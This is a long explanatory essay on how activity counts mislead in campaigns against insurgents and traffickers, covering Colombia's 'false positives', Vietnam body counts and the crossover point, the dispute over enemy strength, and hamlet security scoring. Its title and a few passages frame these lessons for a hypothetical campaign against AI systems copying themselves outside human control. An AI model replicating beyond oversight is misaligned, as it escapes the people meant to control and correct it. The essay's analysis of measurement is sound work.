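# Misleading success metrics in campaigns against insurgents and traffickers, and what to measure against an autonomous AI population

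## What suppression campaigns count and why the count can mislead

A degradation campaign is a sustained effort to weaken an opponent through repeated removals, with no single decisive victory expected. Governments run such campaigns against insurgents, drug traffickers, terrorist organisations and networks of hijacked computers. They remove fighters, shipments, leaders or machines, and the opponent replaces some or all of what it loses. A similar campaign might one day be necessary against AI systems that copy themselves outside human control, although nobody has yet found a self-sustaining population of them. Because a campaign may last for years or never end, the people running it need interim signs of whether it is working.

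In November 2026, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the tribunal that grew out of Colombia's 2016 peace agreement, found that Colombian soldiers had murdered 2,702 people between 2002 and 2008 and presented them as enemy fighters killed in combat, according to Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026). The murders peaked in 2007. The tribunal found that the number of combat deaths had become the army's main indicator of success in that period.

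### Resources, activity and effect

A campaign's resources include money, troops and patrol hours. An activity measure counts what the campaign did with them, such as arrests made or tonnes of cocaine seized. An effect measure tracks changes in the opponent or in the harm it causes, for example how many fighters it can field or how often it attacks.

These figures can move independently of one another. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) reports that Colombia had about 160,000 soldiers in 2002 and nearly three times as many by the end of the decade. From 2003 to 2008 the country also rewarded kills with money, holidays and promotions. The paper measures the effect by attacks by guerrillas and by paramilitary groups, and it finds no decline in either in the areas where commanders had most to gain from a high kill count.

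### Replacement

The opponent's strength follows a simple balance:

change in strength = replacements − losses

Replacements are the new members, leaders, shipments or copies that make up for the opponent's losses. Losses include everyone the campaign removes, plus anyone who deserts or retires. Suppose an organisation has 2,000 members and a campaign removes 100 of them a month, with no other losses. If the organisation recruits 80 people a month, it shrinks by 20 a month and has 1,760 members after a year. If it recruits 120, it grows by 20 a month and has 2,240. In both cases the campaign reports 1,200 removals for the year, equal to 60 per cent of the organisation's original membership.

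A lower count can accompany a better result. An organisation that loses 50 members a month and recruits 20 shrinks by 30 a month, faster than one that loses 100 and recruits 80, which shrinks by 20.

Removals can also affect recruitment. The death of a fighter may frighten off a would-be recruit, or it may lead the fighter's brothers to join. If each removal draws in, on average, 0.8 recruits who would otherwise have stayed at home, the campaign has to remove five people to make the organisation one person smaller. If each removal draws in 1.2 recruits, the organisation grows, and a faster campaign makes it grow faster. Acemoglu and colleagues cite several studies in which bombing and other strategies of military dominance proved counterproductive.

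### Detection

A second identity governs what the campaign sees:

what it finds = what exists × detection rate

The detection rate is the share of the opponent's members or shipments that the campaign finds in a given period. An army that finds 5 per cent of 2,000 fighters in a month finds 100. It would also find 100 if it found 2.5 per cent of 4,000 fighters.

If the monthly count then rises to 150, the enemy may have grown to 3,000. The army may instead have sent out 50 per cent more patrols, or the same number with better informants. The enemy may even have shrunk to 1,000, if the army now finds 15 per cent of it each month. The count depends on both the enemy's strength and the detection rate, so somebody has to estimate one of them by other means.

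The same problem affects the count of Colombia's murdered civilians. In November 2026 the tribunal raised its total for 1990 to 2016 from 7,837 to 7,961, according to El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos* (2026). The 124 added victims were not new killings. The tribunal builds its total by merging databases, reports and testimony, so the total can grow as that work continues. For 2002 to 2008 alone, the figure of 2,702 covers the deaths whose circumstances the tribunal has judicially established, while Europa Press' *La JEP señala a diez generales del Ejército de Colombia* (2026) also gives an approximate total of 6,402.

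A falling count is just as ambiguous, because it can mean that the enemy is shrinking or that the enemy has become harder to find. Colombian forces killed fewer real guerrillas during the years of rewards, partly because the guerrillas had withdrawn to more remote areas, according to Acemoglu and colleagues.

Together the two identities imply that a campaign can halve its opponent without a lasting rise in its monthly count. Suppose the organisation of 2,000 recruits exactly 100 people a month, and the campaign finds and removes 5 per cent of the members each month. Losses equal recruits, so the organisation stays at 2,000. Then the campaign doubles its detection rate to 10 per cent. In the first month it removes 200 people. As the organisation shrinks, there are fewer members to find, and after a year it has about 1,280 members and the monthly count is down to 128. The organisation eventually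 settles at 1,000 members, and the campaign again removes 100 a month. A minister who followed only the count would see a short burst of success and then a long decline, even though the organisation was shrinking throughout.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the examples so far, nobody has had a reason to cheat. Once rewards depend on a number, people change their behaviour to influence it, and two well-known laws describe the effects.

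In the early 1970s central banks set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns were in the measures the banks had targeted. The British economist Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, concluded that any regularity seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (*Problems of Monetary Management*, 1984). He later called this a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation (*Goodhart's law*, 2018). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the form that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

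The original relationship between a count and what it measures may have been real. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, stressed that Goodhart's law concerns genuine regularities that depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. When soldiers gain nothing from a high number of reported kills, the number may follow enemy losses fairly well. Offering two weeks' leave for a kill changes the conditions that made it reliable. *Goodhart's law* adds that authorities that have set a target also want to show that they have met it, and may overlook manipulation to claim success.

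The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion at about the same time from studying social programmes. He argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. He went further than Goodhart by arguing that the indicator will also tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Some forces under pressure to raise it failed to record complaints. Burglars could also get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed, so the pressure distorted sentencing as well as the clearance rate.

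Colombia fits Campbell's version closely. Acemoglu and colleagues found that local courts got worse during the reward years in places where colonels commanded a larger share of the brigades. A possible explanation from their theory is that officers who profit from false reports have a motive to weaken the judges who might expose them.

### Three separate failures

A count can mislead because people report it falsely, because they divert effort to whatever is counted, or because it accurately measures the wrong thing.

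The murdered civilians whom Colombians call "false positives" are an extreme case of false reporting. A secret army directive of November 2005 set rewards for killing or capturing members of illegal groups. The rewards were in principle for outside informants, but the text did not exclude soldiers, and some soldiers collected them. No superior had to authorise an operation in advance, and intelligence produced afterwards could justify a killing. Soldiers planted weapons on the bodies and sometimes staged the scene carelessly, leaving one victim with his boots on the wrong feet.

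The economists model an officer who can spend effort on fighting guerrillas or on murdering civilians. His superiors see only a combined score:

observed performance = q<sub>T</sub> + α q<sub>F</sub>

Here q<sub>T</sub> is the number of real guerrillas killed and q<sub>F</sub> the number of civilians killed, both on a logarithmic scale. The factor α lies between 0 and 1 and is higher where local courts are weaker. At α = 0 a murdered civilian adds nothing to the officer's record, and at α = 1 the deception works completely. A bigger reward for the score increases both kinds of killing, and it increases the murder of civilians most where courts are weak and commanders are most eager for promotion. In Colombia those commanders were colonels, because promotion to general is the hardest step in the career. The army had grown so fast that it put colonels in charge of brigades that generals used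 to lead.

The model also allows for civilians killed by accident in real fighting. Such accidents should rise and fall with genuine combat deaths, but in the data for 2000 to 2010 false positives surged while genuine combat deaths fell. False positives rose more where colonels led more of the brigades and courts were weaker, and that difference vanished after 2008, when the press exposed the killings and the government withdrew the incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues do not present these estimates as causal, because something else that changed over the same years could have contributed. One brigade offers a more direct comparison. Its reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60 after a general replaced the colonel in command and began to investigate.

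In a November 2026 ruling, the tribunal named ten retired generals as bearing the greatest responsibility. Seven must now decide whether to acknowledge it. The other three had already refused, and the tribunal sent their cases to its prosecutors, Radio Santa Fe reported.

A metric can divert effort even when everyone reports truthfully. Soviet nail factories made large nails when planners set their targets by weight and small ones when planners set them by number, and they reported their output accurately. In the Philippines, a police officer told Amnesty International, in an interview that Acemoglu and colleagues quote, that his unit earned 8,000 to 15,000 pesos for each person it killed in an anti-drug operation and nothing for an arrest, although an arrest also removes a dealer and a live prisoner can give information. The Colombian directive skewed incentives in a similar way, since it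 capped the number of rewards for top guerrilla leaders at 15 and set no limit for the rank and file. If a campaign hunted only foot soldiers, an auditor who checked every body against every report would find nothing wrong. Campbell expected several imperfect indicators together to resist this kind of distortion better than one, though he acknowledged that not everyone agreed.

Honest, well-directed people can accurately count the wrong thing. A campaign that removes 100 of its opponent's members a month while the opponent recruits 120 would have this problem even if nobody's pay or promotion depended on the number, so Goodhart's law and Campbell's law don't explain it. A customs service can weigh every tonne of cocaine it seizes and still not know how much got through. A tally of rogue AI copies shut down would be equally uninformative without some idea of how many had started up. Better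 auditing would make such counts more trustworthy but not more relevant.

### Why agencies count activity anyway

Activity measures are quick to collect. A patrol knows the same day how many people it arrested, whereas estimating an insurgency's strength can take months of work with informants and captured documents. Activity measures also take little extra work, because the numbers are already in the reports that units file.

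Ease of attribution matters at least as much. When a soldier kills a guerrilla, it is clear who did it, but when attacks decline, the causes are usually in dispute. Colombia's main paramilitary federation demobilised between 2003 and 2007 after talks with the government, while the army was rewarding kills. If violence had dropped sharply, a minister could not easily have told how much of the credit belonged to the army. A table of kills by brigade avoids the same difficulty for a headquarters comparing commanders, and the colonel whose brigade reported 181 kills a year wanted to be at the top of that table.

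The legislature that pays for the campaign also wants a figure it can compare with last year's. An activity count usually rises with funding, because a larger budget pays for more patrols and more patrols find more people. But a measure of the campaign's effect may worsen for reasons outside anyone's control. Campbell explained that administrators avoid this risk because they promise too much to win support for a programme, and an evaluation of the programme then becomes a judgement on them.

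Activity counts are still useful. Removals are part of the losses in the replacement balance, so an honest count of them, together with a decent estimate of recruitment, helps show whether the opponent is shrinking. Much depends on who does the counting. Acemoglu and colleagues quote a rule from the economist Canice Prendergast against performance pay for anyone who both diagnoses a problem and cures it. Colombian soldiers did both when they decided who was a guerrilla and then collected the reward for killing him. Recruitment is harder to estimate than removals are to count. In Vietnam, the American command compared its count of enemy dead with estimates of how many replacements the enemy could find, and waited for the first to exceed the second.

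## Body counts in Vietnam, 1965 to 1973

The United States sent ground combat troops to South Vietnam in 1965, when its government seemed close to losing to a communist insurgency. The troops fought the Viet Cong, whose fighters came mostly from the South, and the regular army of North Vietnam. General William Westmoreland led the American command in Saigon, the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), from 1964 to 1968. His strategy was a very large degradation campaign, and its best-known activity measure was the body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported after a fight.

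### Why the Americans counted the dead

In Vietnam, holding ground no longer indicated success. Daddis (2009), in *No Sure Victory*, contrasts this with Normandy in 1944, where a commander could follow his progress on a map as units came ashore, took towns and crossed lines drawn in advance on the way to Germany. American troops could break up a Viet Cong unit, but the survivors only had to wait until the troops left (Askonas 2017, *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*). Washington also never allowed a large ground invasion of Laos or North Vietnam. The army therefore placed much of its hope on killing enemy soldiers in the South faster than the enemy could replace them, according to *The War in Numbers* (2024).

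Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, had made his name by applying statistics to air operations in the Second World War, and he wanted numbers about Vietnam too. "[T]hings you can count, you ought to count," he wrote in his memoirs (quoted in Blanken and Lepore 2012, *Performance Measurement in Military Operations*). His influence was probably not decisive, because military briefings stayed heavily statistical long after he left.

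Before 1965 the Americans looked mainly at two ratios between the South Vietnamese government's forces and the insurgents, one for men lost and one for weapons captured. The weapons figures were much more reliable. Other early measures recorded only American and South Vietnamese effort, and some did harm. In 1964 American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. The patrols moved to crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly, and away from waters where they were more likely to meet insurgents.

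History News Network traces the body count to the later years of the Korean War, when the front had stalled and neither army was taking much territory. *Body counts and "success" in the Vietnam and Korean Wars* (Gartner and Myers, 1994) compares the two conflicts. Korea had a fixed front and Vietnam had none, but in both wars commanders could no longer tell from the map who was winning.

### The crossover point

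In February 1966 McNamara and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, met Westmoreland in Honolulu and gave him his goals for the year. Several goals concerned effects, such as the share of the population living in secure areas. Another was to inflict losses at least as fast as the enemy could put men into the field. Daddis writes that Westmoreland believed inflicting these losses had to come first and that larger efforts to secure the countryside would follow.

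The moment when losses overtook replacements was the crossover point. It arrives when:

killed + disabled or dead from wounds + captured + deserted > recruits in the South + arrivals from the North

The count of enemy dead came from the units that did the fighting. Soldiers counted bodies where the terrain and enemy fire let them, and their commander radioed a number to his superiors. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, described radio calls in which he said he did not know the count and the person on the other end told him to make one up. Rear headquarters kept the tallies on large chalkboards. After every significant operation, the commander also wrote a report for MACV, the American military command in Vietnam.

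MACV's staff in Saigon added an allowance for the wounded to the count of enemy dead. For every 100 known dead, they assumed that another 28 men would die of their wounds or never fight again, and by 1967 they had raised this to 35. The number of prisoners came from the camps, and the number of defectors from the South Vietnamese government's reception centres. MACV's intelligence officers estimated the enemy's strength, its recruits and its arrivals from the North. Systems analysts in the Pentagon then examined the figures and sent about 350 copies of a monthly report to officials and commanders. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) collects every article from the report.

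An article of February 1967 shows how much the estimate of enemy losses depended on assumptions. Units had reported an average of 1,070 bodies a week in 1966, and analysts had put all enemy losses at 2,280 a week. Then an intelligence conference held by the American command for the Pacific changed three of the rules. It cut the allowance for wounds from 50 to 35 per 100 dead. It dropped the assumption that there was one unrecorded deserter for every recorded defector. It also limited the count of captives to prisoners of war in the camps, since the old figure had included everyone detained, even innocent civilians. These changes alone cut the estimate by 24 per cent, to 1,730 a week.

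According to Blanken and Lepore, official statistics showed that the crossover point, when enemy losses exceed replacements, had arrived in December 1966. Pentagon analysts later reconstructed that year's figures for the enemy's combat units alone. They estimated that these units lost 44,900 men but still grew from 92,300 to 112,900, so they must have absorbed about 65,500 replacements, about 55,300 of them from the North. Strength fell by 13,000 in the last quarter, which gave some support to the claim that the crossover had arrived, but one quarter's decline in a year of overall growth was weak evidence of a turning point. The analysts also warned that their estimates rested on "a pyramid of unsubstantiated assumptions".

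Officials in Washington knew that units overstated enemy losses. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b*, from the Defense Department's secret history of the war, records one defence of the counts: the bias was reasonably consistent, so the trend was still informative. If every unit always adds 30 per cent, a rise in the count does reflect a rise in deaths. But finding the crossover point, where enemy losses exceed replacements, requires comparing the count with an estimate from another source. Suppose the enemy loses 100 men a week and replaces 110. Its force grows by 10 a week, but a steady 30 per cent exaggeration raises the reported losses to 130, so the force appears to shrink by 20 a week.

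### How commanders inflated the count

In September 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general turned political scientist, sent a questionnaire to the 173 army generals who had held commands in Vietnam. Frank Jones of the US Army War College reports that 64 per cent completed it. On the body count, 61 per cent answered "often inflated", 26 per cent thought it accurate within reason, and 3 per cent considered it an underestimate. The rest gave another answer or none. The kill ratio, which compares enemy dead with friendly dead, was a misleading way to estimate progress according to 55 per cent.

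The survey's wording limits what the 61 per cent figure shows. Mueller's *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam* (1980) notes that a general could consistently believe both that officers often inflated the count and that it was reasonably accurate. Kinnard later told the Washington Post that 61 per cent had called the count grossly exaggerated, which was harsher than the answer they had ticked. But some written comments were that harsh. One general called the false reporting "a blot on the honor of the Army". Another wrote that many commanders filed false reports to avoid losing their commands, according to History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*.

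The pressure to report high counts came from how the army judged its officers. Field commanders usually served for six or twelve months, and winning a district's loyalty took much longer. Killing the enemy, or claiming to have done so, was the most reliable way to show a result before an evaluation, and a low count hurt a commander's chances of promotion. *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) reprints a version of an exchange Kinnard overheard, in which a colonel told a general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find and the general replied, "Well, brigade commanders aren't." In a 1970 army study, quoted in Wikipedia's *Vietnam War body count controversy*, young officers lower in the ranks said that superiors had given them quotas and sent them back to recount until the number was high enough. This is an example of Goodhart's law, as Askonas points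 out. He argues that a body count collected in total secrecy would have stayed a useful measure.

General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, said he didn't know his division's body count and didn't much care, according to HistoryNet.

Julian Ewell, who led the 9th Infantry Division, cared a great deal about body counts. From December 1968 to May 1969 his division ran Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta, a densely populated rice-growing region in the south. The division claimed 10,899 enemy dead and lost 267 Americans, but it captured only 748 weapons, according to Type Investigations (2008). That is roughly one weapon for every 15 enemy reported dead, and 41 enemy reported dead for every American killed. *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins*, from the US government's Vietnam War Commemoration, gives almost the same figures in round numbers.

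Captured weapons are a useful check on body counts because an officer can invent a body more easily than a rifle. A shortage of weapons does not prove that the dead were civilians, since retreating fighters tried to carry off their arms. In one captured notebook that the Pentagon analysts had, an insurgent recorded more than 20 killed and only two rifles and a carbine lost in an operation in late 1965. But the gap between reported deaths and captured weapons in Speedy Express was wide enough that journalists began to question the count, and some alleged that the division had killed large numbers of civilians. The scale of such killing is still in dispute. Kulik and Zinoman (2014), in *Misrepresenting Atrocities*, argue that Nick Turse's *Kill Anything That Moves*, a wider indictment of American conduct in Vietnam, distorts the war.

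Askonas writes that officials responsible for winning over the countryside were furious because the operation had undone years of their work. But Westmoreland's successor, Creighton Abrams, gave Ewell a higher command. Westmoreland had earlier commended the brigade whose soldiers killed the villagers of My Lai in March 1968, based on its false report of 128 enemy dead.

### Did the total exaggerate enemy losses?

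False reports by individual units do not prove that the overall estimate was too high, because the army also missed many deaths. Crews who bombed a forest or shelled a hillside could seldom go there to count the dead. The enemy carried off its dead when it could, and men died of malaria on the journey south. According to *The War in Numbers*, uncounted deaths roughly equalled the false claims and may have exceeded them. American figures list 851,000 communist soldiers killed in action from 1965 to 1972. Vietnam's official history gives 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing for the whole war, though such round numbers suggest rough estimates.

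Askonas reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds, judging that the American estimates were off by no more than 15 or 20 per cent. He attributes the largest share of the reported dead to artillery and bombing, where assessments were more controlled and cautious than those of infantry patrols. The worst distortion, he writes, occurred in the field, where officers took the count as their goal.

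The more sceptical estimates date from the war and soon after it. Early in 1967 MACV tried to confirm its body count using 70 captured documents, including account books, mess registers and medical reports. Its staff calculated what share of each unit had died, averaged the shares and applied the average to the enemy's total estimated strength. This gave about 58,000 dead for 1966, close to the body count of 55,524.

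The Pentagon analysts found serious faults in MACV's estimate of losses. MACV had treated every document as covering a single month, though some covered several. It had recorded one unit's loss of 67 of its 596 men over six months as a loss of 11 per cent in one month. The documents that mentioned deaths also came only from combat units, which fought more than village guerrillas or supply troops did. In 1968 the analysts made their own estimate from 84 documents and arrived at a very different balance of losses for 1965 to 1967.

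| Enemy losses, 1965–67 | Official figure | Analysts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Killed in action | 179,100 | 127,400 |
| Dead or disabled from wounds | 62,900 | 19,400 |
| Dead or disabled from disease | none counted | 96,500 |
| Deserted or defected | 38,400 | 133,800 |
| Captured | 9,100 | 9,100 |
| Total | 289,400 | 386,200 |

By this estimate, the body count was about 40 per cent too high and MACV's total was about 25 per cent too low. The analysts trusted their figures for the killed more than those for disease, which they had estimated very indirectly, and they expected the true total to lie between 300,000 and 400,000. Their table suggests that MACV was overstating the deaths its own units caused and understating many of the enemy's other losses.

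Mueller thought the official total of 950,765 communist battle deaths between 1965 and 1974 was a considerable overestimate, and preferred 500,000 to 600,000. Vietnam's official toll is much higher, which weakens his case, though it may include deaths from disease that a count of battle deaths would leave out. The disagreement matters less to the crossover point than it may seem, because on any of these estimates the enemy suffered enormous losses and was still able to fight.

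### Replacements and the initiative

Mueller estimates that the communist side lost 2.5 to 3 per cent of its prewar population in battle. In a data set of 100 international wars since 1816, he found that hardly any of the hundreds of participants had lost even 2 per cent. Japan lost about 1.4 per cent in the Second World War before it surrendered. American leaders had assumed that Hanoi would reach a breaking point and give up or negotiate. Mueller concludes that they had good historical grounds for this assumption, and that North Vietnam was an extraordinary exception. Rusk admitted in 1971 that he had underestimated North Vietnam's determination.

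The crossover point depends on how many men the enemy can supply, and the breaking point on how many it is willing to lose. A campaign could reach the crossover point and still not reach the breaking point for years, while an enemy with plenty of recruits might lose the will to fight. North Vietnam had both the men and the will. Pentagon analysts found in 1968 that it could continue for at least three more years at that year's exceptionally high rate of loss.

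The enemy also had considerable control over its own rate of loss. *The Strategy of Attrition*, which the analysts published in May 1967 and Thayer reprints, classified 56 firefights from 1966 by how they began. Each involved at least a platoon, about 40 men. The enemy ambushed or assaulted American troops in 37 of them. In seven more, advancing Americans ran into an alerted enemy in hidden positions. The enemy therefore had the advantage of surprise in 44 fights, or 79 per cent. American units ambushed a moving enemy in only five.

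The analysts also read 77 reports that commanders had written after operations in 1966. The reports listed 9,458 enemy casualties, but only about 38 per cent were described well enough to classify. Where the analysts could tell who had sought the contact, it was the enemy in 62 per cent of cases. A separate army study of battles in late 1965 and early 1966 found that the enemy started 88 per cent of the fights. Each set of evidence has gaps. The 56 firefights were those for which detailed narratives existed, and most of the casualties in the 77 reports remained unexplained. But all three sets suggest that the enemy usually initiated the fighting.

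The enemy could therefore lower its losses whenever they became too high, by avoiding large battles and relying on mortars, small raids and terrorism. The analysts concluded that attrition could not succeed against an enemy that did this unless American tactics changed. The enemy largely controlled how often it was detected, so a falling body count might mean only that it was resting its men.

The analysts had already noticed that extra American effort was achieving little. Between the last quarter of 1965 and the last quarter of 1966, the number of days allied battalions spent on operations almost doubled and armed helicopter sorties doubled to 28,600 a month, but enemy losses hardly changed.

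A second article, in September 1968, tested the idea statistically. If the Americans held the initiative, deaths on both sides should have risen and fallen with the pace of American operations. The analysts found little or no such relationship, but enemy attacks accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation in both enemy and American combat deaths. In July 1968 enemy deaths dropped sharply although the allies were still operating at a very high level. The correlation with enemy attacks is limited evidence, because a large offensive raises both attacks and deaths almost by definition, but the near absence of a relationship with American operations is harder to dismiss.

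Askonas defends the body count but accepts both criticisms, that the Americans vastly underestimated the casualties Hanoi would bear and its ability to control its losses by choosing when to fight. He argues that these errors caused the attrition strategy to fail, and that the count at MACV's level was sound enough. Kinnard's generals and the Pentagon analysts give reason to doubt how sound it was. But even a perfect count would have misled anyone who took the enemy's losses as a direct measure of American pressure.

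### The dispute over enemy strength

The calculation could be checked against an estimate of the enemy's strength, which should have been falling if losses exceeded replacements. MACV kept a running estimate called the order of battle, and in 1967 MACV and the Central Intelligence Agency fought bitterly over it.

MACV's estimate for regular combat units, 79,600 men in January 1966, was fairly careful. Its estimates for the other categories were close to invention. It listed 39,175 political cadres, the party members and administrators who ran areas under communist control, and repeated that exact number until October 1967. Its figure for guerrillas and village militia also did not change for well over a year.

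By May 1967 MACV's intelligence chief, General Joseph McChristian, had better estimates that would have roughly doubled the number of political cadres and raised the number of guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland blocked the change because he feared how the press, Congress and the president would react. The CIA had known for some time that MACV's figures were too low and had been waiting for McChristian to correct them. It pressed for higher numbers at a series of conferences that summer. The lowest estimates that MACV's analysts could defend put total enemy strength well above 400,000, but the official total, already released to the press, was 297,000. One of those analysts later published an account titled "Being Ordered to Lie".

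McChristian's successor, General Phillip Davidson, told his officers that headquarters would not accept a figure higher than the one the press was reporting. Westmoreland and Abrams, then his deputy, proposed leaving the militia out of the total. In September the order of battle, MACV's estimate of enemy strength, was 295,840. In October the figures for guerrillas and support troops rose significantly, but MACV had removed the militia and the political cadres, so the total dropped to 235,852.

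The commanders changed the definition to keep the strength estimate from rising, although there was a reasonable case for leaving out part-time militiamen, who mostly stayed near their villages, and party officials who did not fight. If the body count still included dead militiamen after living ones had been dropped from the strength estimate, the two figures covered different populations, and the crossover calculation was incoherent.

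Pressure to report lower numbers soon extended to the remaining categories. In August Davidson had told his staff that the figure for combat strength, and for guerrillas especially, "must take a steady and significant downward trend" because he was convinced this reflected reality. Within months MACV was underreporting even North Vietnamese regulars, just as they were moving south in large numbers. In November 1967 Westmoreland went to Washington and spoke of light at the end of the tunnel. President Lyndon Johnson's popularity, which had long been sinking, rose by ten points in a month.

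At the end of January 1968 the communists launched the Tet offensive, attacking across South Vietnam. MACV's records for the first full day of the offensive listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South. Within a month its officers had quietly revised the figure for that date to 77,800, and by July they had raised it to 93,501, which meant the original estimate had missed about two in every five men. According to *The War in Numbers*, warnings of an offensive might have carried more weight if MACV had reported the build-up.

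Measured by attrition, Tet was a success for the Americans, because the communists lost tens of thousands of men and came out of the offensive seriously weakened. But it badly undermined the claim of progress. An enemy supposedly losing men faster than it could replace them had mounted the largest offensive of the war up to that point, then kept up heavy combat for 21 weeks, killing an average of 403 Americans a week. In late February the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked to increase the force in Vietnam from 506,000 to about 732,000. Johnson approved only a small increase, and on 31 March he announced that he would not run for re-election.

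Uncertainty about enemy strength continued after the offensive. In June 1968 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the director of central intelligence, in the memorandum *North Vietnam's Ability To Withstand Manpower Attrition* (1968), that any estimate of North Vietnamese troops in the South would be "tenuous" while so many were still arriving. The dispute over the 1967 figures reached the courts in 1982, when Westmoreland sued CBS over a documentary that accused him of conspiring to suppress intelligence. American ground troops withdrew in the years after 1968, and the last combat forces left in 1973. North Vietnam lost between 50,000 and 100,000 men in a failed offensive in 1972 but won the war in 1975.

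### A model of the wrong proxy

Blanken and Lepore offer a formal explanation of why a government might choose such a measure, believe it and fight longer as a result. Their model has a superior, the political leadership in Washington, and a commander, the armed forces in the field. The true value of what the commander achieves is

v(a, ω)

where a is the action he takes and ω is the state of the war, for instance whether the enemy is weak or strong. The commander knows ω. The superior can observe neither the action, nor the state, nor the value. He can only pick a metric, p(a, ω), look at the number it produces and reward high readings with medals and promotions.

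In the model, professional soldiers don't shirk. They use all the resources they are given, but they may use them for different ends. The size of the reward hardly matters, because even a small one is enough to steer a commander who cares about it. Some commanders care only about v and ignore the metric. Others maximise p, because they can't see v or have no stake in it. The superior believes with probability μ that his commander is the first kind.

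A metric therefore both informs the superior and encourages the commander to choose some actions over others. It can do one of these perfectly and fail at the other. In an example from the paper, the superior needs a value of at least 10 to end the war.

| Enemy | Attack | True value v | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Direct | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak | Indirect | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong | Direct | 2 | 0 | 2 |
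| Strong | Indirect | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Under metric 1, a commander who wants a high score always chooses the better attack. The score is then always 1, so his superior cannot distinguish a value of 20 from a value of 5 and keeps fighting a war he may already have won. Under metric 2, the same commander always chooses the worse attack. The superior can then tell from the score whether the enemy is weak (1) or strong (2), but the value never reaches 10 and the war goes on.

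Two results follow for a superior who has a commander of the metric-chasing kind and isn't sure of it. He invests too much in information and too little in incentives, since incentives are wasted on a commander who would have done the right thing anyway. He is also too optimistic. For any given reading of the metric, he expects

μ × (value if the commander pursues the goal) + (1 − μ) × (value if the commander pursues the metric)

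The same body count reflects more progress when the commander pursued the goal than when he pursued the count. Suppose a month's count is worth 12 from a commander who killed only where it helped, and 2 from one who killed wherever he could. A superior who thinks the two kinds of commander are equally likely expects a value of 7, but if he has the second kind, the true value is 2.

A misleading success metric lengthens a war in three ways. The commander works on the wrong things, so the goal stays out of reach. His superior learns less about the conflict and uses resources badly. The superior also struggles to tell whether he has reached the goal. Over-optimism makes this worse, because a leader who thinks he is close to winning has less reason to change the strategy or stop.

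Blanken and Lepore treat the Second World War as the easy case. The army drafted men for the duration of the war, so they went home when they had won, and destroying the enemy's forces clearly led to victory. In Vietnam, soldiers served one-year tours and went home regardless of the outcome, while career officers needed results for their records. The political goal was a South Vietnamese government that could survive on its own. Heavy firepower raised the body count but drove villagers away from that government, so pursuing a higher count undermined the goal. McNamara later acknowledged this conflict.

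The model fits the history loosely in places. It treats the army as a single actor and leaves out false reporting, an omission the paper acknowledges in a note. The paper's main example of over-optimism is Westmoreland's visit to Washington in 1967, but he belonged to the military side, which in the model knows the true state of the war. Some of the supposedly deceived superiors had doubts much earlier. In December 1965 McNamara told Johnson that "[w]e have been too optimistic", and in October 1966 he wrote to the president that he saw no reasonable way to end the war soon (Macmillan's *Reading the American Past* prints the memorandum). The count seems to have done more to sustain a public case for the war and the confidence of many officials than to deceive McNamara, who had asked for it.

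Blanken and Lepore advise looking for a measure that responds to a commander's choices in the same way as the political goal does, in as many circumstances as possible. The body count failed that test whenever killing more people reduced support for the government. Assessing who controlled each village came closer to passing, and the Americans also began doing this in 1967.

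## Scoring control of villages and districts, 1967 to 2021

In 1967 the American and South Vietnamese governments began grading hamlets, the small settlements that make up a Vietnamese village, by how secure they were. The programme, called the Hamlet Evaluation System, gave them a measure of effect to use alongside the body count. The Central Intelligence Agency designed the first version, based on a US Marines scoring matrix.

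### How a hamlet got its grade

At first the American adviser in each district gave every hamlet a letter, from A for very secure to E for very insecure, based on his own impression. Two studies in 1968 found that the letters did not always match actual conditions, so the United States hired a defence consulting firm to build a more objective system. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, describe the revised system in detail.

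From July 1969 the advisers and their subordinates answered 169 questions about each hamlet, a few monthly and most quarterly. They worked with South Vietnamese district and province chiefs, who visited hamlets and interviewed residents. The questions covered, for example, whether an armed Viet Cong unit was present, whether the local government collected taxes, whether children could get to a primary school and whether farmers had left fields fallow because working them was too dangerous.

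A mainframe computer turned the answers into a grade. It sorted most of the questions into 19 groups and scored each group separately. It started with equal odds that the hamlet was an A, B, C, D or E. For each answer, it then looked up how likely that answer was for a hamlet of each grade, and updated the odds with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of A hamlets would report no attack in a given month, and 70, 50, 30 and 10 per cent of B, C, D and E hamlets. A hamlet that reports no attack then has a 36 per cent chance of being an A, and chances of 28, 20, 12 and 4 per cent for the other grades. With 5 points for an A down to 1 for an E, its expected score is

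5 × 0.36 + 4 × 0.28 + 3 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.12 + 1 × 0.04 = 3.8

The computer rounded this to the nearest whole number, so the hamlet scored 4, or B, for that group of questions. It then merged the 19 rounded scores two or three at a time until one grade remained. When it merged two scores, it averaged them and rounded down, so a 5 and a 4 became a 4.

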